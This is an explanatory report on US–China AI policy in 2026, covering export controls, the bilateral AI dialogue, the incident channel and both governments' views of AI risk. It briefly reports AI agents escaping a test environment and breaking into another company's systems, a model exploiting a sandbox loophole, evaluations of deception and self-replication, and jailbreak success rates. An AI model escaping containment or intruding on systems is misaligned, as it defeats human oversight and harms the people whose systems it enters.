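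On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of a chip's computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a frontier model.

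Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted many American companies operating there. It also tightened the rules for foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs. The public can comment until January 19, so the details may change while the rule is in force.

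The rule's official purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to evade existing controls. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Commerce would normally have written it, but the department was under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action against the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Later that month, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

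How much the November rule matters depends on enforcement. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published by Rhodium Group, a US research firm, estimates that strict controls on remote access, smuggling and H200 sales would double America's lead in available compute in 2027, from six times China's total to twelve. By 2030 the lead could be between five and seventeen times, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. Rhodium's researchers think Washington will probably take a middle course, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, is among those who argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to do without American chips.

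Congress may go further. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would press allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Companies in those two countries make some of the machines that China cannot yet replace. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the bill by May. In mid-November, a proposal to make those allies match US restrictions was still pending in the Senate. A separate bill, passed by the House, would write controls on remote access into law.

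### Distillation and the Chinese models already in America

Chip controls are less effective if a Chinese company can learn from an American model through its API. Before the leaders' May summit, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". According to Fudan University, the memorandum alleged that foreign actors, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. It called for government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences.

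Anthropic made a similar case during the summit, warning that Chinese developers could narrow the gap with American models to a few months by combining distillation, rented compute and loopholes in the export rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, so the allegation needs more evidence than the company's word. Distillation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, since a customer who requests millions of answers may be training a competing model or running a busy product.

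The administration has also considered keeping Chinese models out of the United States. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, written soon after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, describes four plans from the previous year:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- Security agencies considered an official warning about Chinese models.
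- The White House considered making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models, using its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July, some of those officials had left, Chinese models had improved and supporters of a ban were trying again, though no ban had been published when Axios reported on their efforts. Sources told Axios that the government was more likely to discourage use of the models through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure than to ban them outright. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

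These plans would restrict imports, unlike the order on Fable and Mythos, which restricts exports. If Washington adopted them and Beijing also stopped licensing new open releases, both governments would be blocking the same models, each for its own reasons.

### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the government controls | Foreign purchases of AI companies and, reportedly, travel by some staff; the draft adds large models, agents, chip design and other AI technology | Advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and large-scale remote use of chips; in June 2026, two named models |
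| Whom it excludes | The draft requires licences for transfers to any foreign country, with easier terms for some uses | The main targets of the chip rules are China and other embargoed countries; the June order covered all foreign nationals |
| Legal basis | The Foreign Trade Law and the export catalogue; investment rules and security reviews | Commerce Department export regulations and, for the two models, a letter to their developer |
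| What stays open | APIs, apps and published weights; new open releases under automatic licences | Most models through APIs; published weights; exports of complete AI systems to approved buyers |

The last American entry refers to the American AI Exports Program, under which the Commerce Department invited groups of companies in March 2026 to propose packages of chips, models and services for sale abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as a dual-track approach, in which Washington reviews chip exports more closely while promoting American AI as a complete system. Both governments want foreigners to depend on their country's technology and want to keep control of the parts that would let a rival do without it.

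The two governments disagree about which parts of AI to protect. Washington mainly guards compute, where it has a large lead. It has also shown that it will shut an API, which rivals can use to distil a closed model. Beijing's draft covers moving a model abroad but does not cover APIs. Chinese developers have less reason to fear distillation because many publish their models' weights.

### Is Beijing copying Washington?

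Chinese policymakers have studied the American system. The commerce ministry says it drew on common international practice when preparing the draft. According to a summary by the consultancy Trivium, reproduced on the website Personal Learnings, Chinese researchers called their country's management of the catalogue "weak" and proposed three tests for deciding which technologies to restrict, explicitly modelled on American practice. The rare-earth controls of 2025 also followed an American pattern. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* (2025) explains that they covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

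One of the tests in China's October draft, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, also appears to be borrowed from the United States. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models that took at least that many operations to train. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. A month after Beijing proposed licences for exporting large models, the administration's November rule formally repealed the control on weights, which was Washington's only standing rule of that kind.

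The timing fits less well with the idea that Beijing simply copied Washington. Beijing acted against Meta's purchase of Manus in April, and Chinese legal experts discussed tiered controls on open-source AI in May, both before Washington's order on Fable and Mythos. The order may have encouraged Chinese officials to go further, but it can't explain why they started. The draft also doesn't copy the order's most drastic measure, cutting foreigners off from an online service. Beijing seems to have borrowed American legal tools, but from a different position. *The Silicon Curtain* compares Beijing's position to that of a supplier guarding something the world depends on, whereas Washington wanted to deny a rival a capability.

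Beijing still seems open to cooperation despite its limits on foreign access. The October draft offers automatic licences for joint research and work on international standards, which would be odd concessions from a government trying to isolate its industry. When announcing the draft, the ministry's spokesperson also called for international dialogue on the spread of AI and the risk of losing control of it. Some see the limits as a sign that Beijing doesn't want to cooperate. Jamison wrote of China's desire to "control and hoard" its capabilities, but he was writing in July, when only leaks were available.

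Some of Beijing's measures make contact harder. Travel curbs can keep Chinese engineers away from foreign colleagues, and the extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization excludes other countries. But Washington has imposed broader restrictions while pursuing talks. It filed the rule on remote access on the day Trump left for Asia, and three days later he and Xi had a warm meeting in Shenzhen. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, had concluded in July that the planned AI dialogue showed the rivalry was changing more than easing, with both governments tightening control of frontier AI. If such controls proved that a government was unwilling to cooperate, they would be evidence against Washington at least as much as Beijing.

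## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI so far?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in 2024, under President Joe Biden, then did not meet about it again for more than two years. Trump and Xi revived the talks in May 2026. They have met twice since and discussed AI both times. In September the two governments published short, nearly identical passages that set up the AI dialogue and promised an incident channel. American officials have since described further understandings on guardrails and military decisions, but Beijing is not known to have confirmed them publicly.

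### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. Both sides acknowledged that AI brings opportunities and serious risks and needs global governance. They produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

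In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the stalled meeting to badly matched delegations, with a mix of political and technical delegates. They recommend that each government send senior officials together with technical experts. Diplomats may be unable to explain how a laboratory tests a model, and engineers may lack the authority to speak for a government.

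Observers were hopeful at the time. In *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a Washington analyst interviewed for China Daily valued the May 2024 meeting mainly because it had opened a channel. That August, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi received Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing, the two sides agreed to arrange a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). That round had not taken place by September 2026, when *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still dated the last official AI dialogue to May 2024. An agreement to hold another round is therefore weak evidence that it will take place.

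The more lasting result of 2024 came on November 16, when Biden and Xi met in Lima during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a document, define "control" or provide for any checks. The understanding was political, so it did not legally bind Biden's successor, who took office two months later. Even so, it limits what a government may do with AI, which is more than the talks since then have achieved in writing.

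### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Asked at a daily briefing on May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

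Bessent proposed something more ambitious, a protocol that would keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. He counted upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside the talks on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina.

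The dialogue that Guo announced in May obliges the two governments only to meet. Neither government's September passage on AI mentions a protocol, so that remains an American proposal. A protocol would presumably oblige each government to regulate its own companies, for instance by making them guard their model weights better. The proposal may well come back, because China's commerce ministry gave the same danger as a reason for its October draft.

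The first talks took another four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials expected to meet before Xi's visit to the United States but had not set dates. They planned to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

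The talks took place in New York on Sunday, September 20. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. They discussed trade and how to carry out earlier trade agreements, and "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

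Chinese state radio later called this the first AI dialogue and said it took place under the trade consultation mechanism. China Daily had described the Geneva meeting in almost the same way, which suggests that Beijing now counts the dialogues from September 2026 and treats the Biden-era talks as separate. This also explains why both governments' September texts announce a new dialogue but refer to the "next" exchange.

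One advantage of having the trade negotiators handle AI is that He Lifeng and Bessent meet often, have worked out agreements before and can get a decision from their presidents. But Xinhua named no AI specialist on either side in its account, so the problem MacCarthy and Schonander saw in Geneva may have become worse. The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and rare earths. If the trade truce collapsed in January, the same few people would have to rescue it and keep the AI dialogue going.

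Four days later Xi and Trump met at the White House. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have more room to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed that they continue the AI dialogue, prevent misuse of the technology together and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Wang Yi and He Lifeng attended.

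Three weeks after Xi said countries should not guard against each other, his government published the draft rules that would require export licences for China's largest models. The draft conflicts with his remarks less than it seems to, because he was talking about dialogue and never offered Washington access to Chinese technology.

### One agreement in two texts

The White House published its list of results in a fact sheet late on Friday, September 25, and China's State Council published its own list on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* sets the two passages on AI side by side. Each is three sentences long, and they differ in a few words.

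| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
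| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The sentences match so closely in structure that officials must have worked from a common draft. The differences are probably deliberate, or at least tolerated.

Berkowitz reported that the White House had announced an agreement by both sides to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not support this, because it uses the ordinary Chinese and English words for AI throughout. Beijing has since made a small concession by quoting Trump's term, though it has not adopted it. In September, Xinhua's Chinese account of Trump's meeting with Xi reported Trump as speaking of "artificial intelligence". In November, Xinhua reported him as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi, a few lines earlier, still spoke of "artificial intelligence".

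The White House text uses the word "superintelligence", which among researchers usually means AI far more capable than any human. Nobody seems to intend that meaning here, since Trump uses the term for AI in general and the Chinese text refers to AI incidents without qualification. But if a government did read the text that way, the channel would cover only incidents involving systems more advanced than most in use, and officials could argue that an incident they didn't want to report fell outside the agreement. A dispute over the wording is unlikely, but an agreed definition would have ruled it out.

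The difference in timing matters more. A meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November," the stricter wording used in every Chinese version, including CCTV News's list and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Under either wording, a dialogue that had not met again by December 1 would have missed the date.

### What the September agreement leaves open

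AI was the seventh of eight points on the Chinese list. Neither passage names the agencies that will run the dialogue, sets a number of meetings per year or requires the participants to produce anything.

The incident channel is even less defined. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could mean a cyberattack that an AI agent carried out without orders, a theft of model weights, or a failure in a military system, and each would require different people on each side.

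Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments created that hotline, a teleprinter link, with a memorandum signed in June 1963, and it opened ten weeks later. An annex specified the circuits, their route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the equipment each side would supply. No comparable document for the AI channel is public. Washington and Beijing have agreed that they want a channel, which is roughly the stage the Americans and Soviets had reached before they negotiated their memorandum.

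The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, which could overlap with the AI channel. CCTV News listed this agreement after the eight numbered points. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a second result alongside the AI channel. If an AI system caused a confrontation between ships or aircraft, the military line might be more useful than the AI channel. Neither government has explained which one its officials should use in such a case.

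The same report concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders personally. That attempt has yet to succeed for AI, since almost everything known about the subject after September comes from the leaders or from Bessent.

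On September 28 a foreign journalist asked Guo Jiakun whether China was changing its position. The journalist said Beijing had long argued for broad, multilateral rules on AI, but the new mechanism looked more like Washington's narrower idea of safety talks and warnings between particular countries. Guo did not accept that China's position had changed, and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He said China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue, Sputnik's Chinese-language service reported.

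The September agreement contains nothing about ethics, development or the United Nations, all of which feature in China's proposals. Beijing accepted a modest bilateral arrangement on terms close to Washington's and kept its wider programme for other forums. Some Chinese scholars see the two as compatible. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that the bilateral talks would provide "dual-engine" leadership for global governance. Smaller countries that joined China's new AI organisation in July may be less keen on the US and China leading together.

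### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC leaders. Washington had filed its new rule on chips and remote computing three days earlier. He Lifeng and Wang Yi again attended for China.

Trump and Xi differed sharply in their public positions on AI regulation. Trump said at the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He argued that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control.

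BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but did not go into a specific definition. The content of the guardrails is therefore unknown. They could be a ban on particular uses, a standard for testing models or the incident channel under another name.

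The evidence for an agreement on guardrails is thin. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that the leaders also agreed to maintain the trade truce, but Reuters wrote a day later that the truce's fate was still open. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention guardrails. It does say that Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, as well as on farm products and energy, so both governments agree that he raised the subject and spoke of it favourably.

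Trump's two remarks don't necessarily conflict. He could reject worldwide regulation, which would involve the United Nations and many smaller countries, and still accept a few limits agreed with China, his main rival. In September he was reluctant to add any guardrails, so if he meant what he said in Shenzhen, he has moved somewhat towards Xi's position, at least on bilateral rules.

The most concrete result in the Chinese account is an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the two sides' label since May for a relationship in which they compete without letting disputes escalate. Xinhua does not report whether the plan will cover AI. In Xinhua's fuller Chinese version, Xi also said that the leaders' agreements needed action and that communication between the two teams had to keep up. He was speaking about the whole relationship,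 but the remark would be natural if officials were behind on what their leaders had promised.

### Bessent on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding on military AI. He called it one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the interview, in which he described the understanding in three ways:

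- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, while the other two cover only major operations. The first would forbid a patrol drone to identify a hostile vehicle and fire on it without human approval. The third would allow this if a commander had launched the drone's operation, and probably also if the engagement was too small to count as major. Both countries are developing weapons that can select targets, so whether the understanding would restrict either military in practice depends on the version.

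"Involved" is equally loose. It covers a human who chooses the target, one who has time to study a machine's choice before approving it, and one who presses a button seconds after a recommendation appears.

Xinhua's accounts of the meeting contain nothing about military decisions. The closest passage is Xi's call to keep AI under human control, which he had also made at the White House in September and which applies to AI in general. The leaders may have discussed the military question and Beijing may have left it out of its account, as governments often do with sensitive matters. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark and Bessent may have reported it as something more specific. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

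Beijing could accept such a rule without much difficulty, because it already accepted the nuclear version in Lima. But until a Chinese official confirms the rule, other governments can't hold Beijing to it, and the Chinese military has no public instruction to follow. The Lima statement is narrower but stronger, because both governments included it in their accounts.

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, and that it also included other safeguards, which he didn't describe. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models.

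### Have the dialogue and the channel started work?

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York organisation that promotes contact between the two countries, Bessent described the AI dialogue as established. He said it was meant to protect both countries from the technology's risks and to prevent misunderstandings. A channel that would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident was still being set up, he said. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported his remarks on November 11.

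That was six and a half weeks after the September agreement, and it is the latest public information on the channel. There is no sign that the two ends are connected or that anyone has used it. The delay alone doesn't mean much, because the Cold War hotline took ten weeks to set up after its memorandum was signed and its equipment specified, and the AI channel didn't reach its tenth week until early December.

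It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, although they date from after mid-November and Bessent was listing the trip's achievements. Officials may have met quietly, the two governments may have missed the date, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. But that conversation could hardly replace the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected, which would have needed experts and preparation.

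Even if they did miss it, they may not have abandoned the dialogue. Plans for the second round promised in 2024 lapsed for two years after an American election and a change of president. This time both leaders are still in office, have publicly endorsed the dialogue and are due to meet again within weeks.

That meeting is the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in mid-December at Trump's golf club near Miami. It would be the fourth between Trump and Xi in 2026. According to AsiaOne, the two leaders have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to the trade truce. No AI agreement has been announced for Miami. The leaders could set a new date for the dialogue, open the channel or put the military understanding in writing, and any of these would need much less negotiation than the tariffs. Bessent said he was approaching the summit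 with "a very realistic point of view".

### Written commitments, oral understandings and plans

None of the AI agreements between Washington and Beijing is a treaty, and neither government would break international law by ignoring them. The agreements differ in how firmly each government has publicly committed to them.

| Result | Who has stated it publicly | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
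| **Written commitments** | | |
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | A principle without definitions or checks |
| An AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | One session in New York beforehand; none confirmed since |
| An incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Being set up in November; not known to work |
| **Oral understandings** | | |
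| Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | No Chinese confirmation found |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Undefined |
| **Plans and proposals** | | |
| An exchange in November | Both governments | Not established that it took place |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | Both governments | No signing confirmed |
| An action plan for strategic stability | China | Agreed in principle; AI content unknown |
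| A protocol on non-state actors | Bessent | No agreed text |

The September commitments create ways for the two governments to talk. They don't limit which models anyone may build, sell or withhold from other countries, so neither the export controls Beijing proposed three weeks later nor Washington's chip rule in November broke them. Only the nuclear statement restricts what either government may do with AI. Bessent's understanding on military decisions would be a second, far broader restriction if Beijing confirmed it and the two sides settled which of his three versions they meant.

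## Do the two governments fear the same dangers from AI?

Both governments worry that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI, and neither wants a machine to start a war by accident. They agree less about whether people could lose control of AI, which Chinese leaders discuss more openly than the White House does. Each government also fears that the other will use AI to attack it, and the steps each takes to protect itself often alarm the other.

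| Danger | Beijing | Washington | Main obstacle to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Gave it as a reason for the October draft | Bessent wants a protocol against it | Disagreement about open weights |
| Accidents in military use | Accepts human control of nuclear weapons; urges caution elsewhere | Accepts the same nuclear rule; Bessent reports a wider understanding | Both militaries are adopting more AI |
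| Loss of human control | Official frameworks have covered it since 2024 | Trump plays it down; American laboratories warn about it | Neither government wants to slow down |
| Attack by the other state | The security minister has named American models as a threat | Officials fear Chinese military use of American models | One side's defence looks threatening to the other |

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

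The two governments agree most about misuse. A terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen could harm both countries, and neither could deter such a group the way it deters a rival state. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, Chinese authorities wrote in their September 2025 safety framework that AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that open-source models make it easier for misuse to spread.

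Chinese officials have covered the subject unevenly, however. The government's arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI's possible role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

The two countries disagree about open weights. US government researchers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard methods of bypassing its safeguards worked 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. That model dates from May 2025, and a year later Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

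Chinese developers reply that defenders need open models too. A model that refuses to discuss hacking may also refuse to help the victim of an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

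### Accidents in military use

In a crisis, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) raises this danger in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen an attack coming from an American company, and Washington might not yet have known about it.

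The incident channel could help in such a case, but only if somebody answers. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line, as Thorbecke (2026) recalls in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

The two governments share a fear of accidents more than a wish to keep AI out of their forces. Both accept that humans should control nuclear weapons, and in September China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations also urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into warfare, has been one of its formal objectives since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for a Washington think tank, finds little sign in the military's public doctrine that anyone is pressing for restraint. Sun Chenghao, another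 CISS researcher, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

### Loss of human control

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI since September 2024. In the first national safety framework, they did not rule out that a future system might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. They made preventing loss of control a principle in the 2025 version. TC260, the standards committee responsible for the framework, published a third version on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating" trend and calls for vigilance about whether it could outrun human control. A few lines later, it names promoting innovation as the first priority.

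In July, Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, a California research institute, quotes the remark in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

It is harder to tell how high a priority Beijing gives the danger. Xue Lan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance, called it the most concerning risk in an interview with Pekingnology. But Concordia AI reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans describe. During cybersecurity tests, at least one Chinese model, Kimi K3, was advanced enough to exploit a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

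The two sides may also mean different things by "control". Chinese literature has no established definition of losing control of AI, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Lee argues that the Communist Party worries first about its own control over information and social order. In a September essay, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Xi's call for "human control" may make an American researcher think of a model that resists being switched off and a Chinese security official think of one that spreads a false story about a leader.

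Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Both governments rejected slowing down in the same month that they agreed to discuss the risks.

### Attack by the other state

On September 13, Chen wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American officials had already worried that Chinese military intelligence would misuse American models. By November, the Trump administration was also considering new disclosure requirements for US companies that use Chinese models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026).

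These fears are similar, but they divide the two governments. Last summer, only "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. This kept it away from criminals, but it also left China facing a powerful hacking tool that it could not use for its own defence. If China builds an equivalent, American officials will have reason to fear it. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side makes itself safer in ways that make the other feel less safe.

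Proposals to slow AI down face the same problem. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. A slowdown might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it could also preserve the American lead. The analyst Lian Jye Su said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies.

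But Beijing may not object to every limit. Before the September talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media argued that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models (Laurie Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Equal limits would still favour whichever country was ahead when they began, but they give the two governments something to negotiate.

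### What Chinese institutions do about frontier risks

China's binding AI rules deal mainly with political content, labelling and consumer protection. Officials rely more on guidance for frontier risks. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law adds no binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The safety framework isn't binding either, although researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) think it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

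Agents have received the most detailed attention. In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the standards committee proposed eight more standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The committee's report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

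The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has less of a government testing role than its foreign counterparts.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a major state-backed institute, does test models. In July 2025 it evaluated 18 large language models in seven risk areas. It sorted the results into three zones: green for ordinary use, yellow for models that need stronger precautions, and red for those whose development or use should stop. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and the Foreign Affairs article report these findings:

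- No model crossed a red line in any area.
- None reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or for AI research beyond human control.
- Most stayed green for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but some reasoning models reached yellow.
- Most showed biological and chemical risks.

The other two areas were persuasion and collusion between AI systems. The mostly reassuring results are now well over a year old, and models have improved a lot since. In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which added harder cyberattack scenarios and tests of whether agents misbehave as they add to their own memory and tools. This version covered five areas and left out collusion and the biological and chemical risks. In August, Concordia AI reported that its own risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed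 a key threshold.

Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China* (2026), published in July, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten. These figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which also cites the writer Nick Corvino's complaint that independent safety researchers have "basically no money".

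The growth in papers is good evidence that Chinese researchers are paying attention to the subject. However, a count of papers measures interest better than influence, and comparing two single months gives only a rough idea of the trend.

### What Chinese developers publish about their tests

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than their researchers do. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to them, and nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

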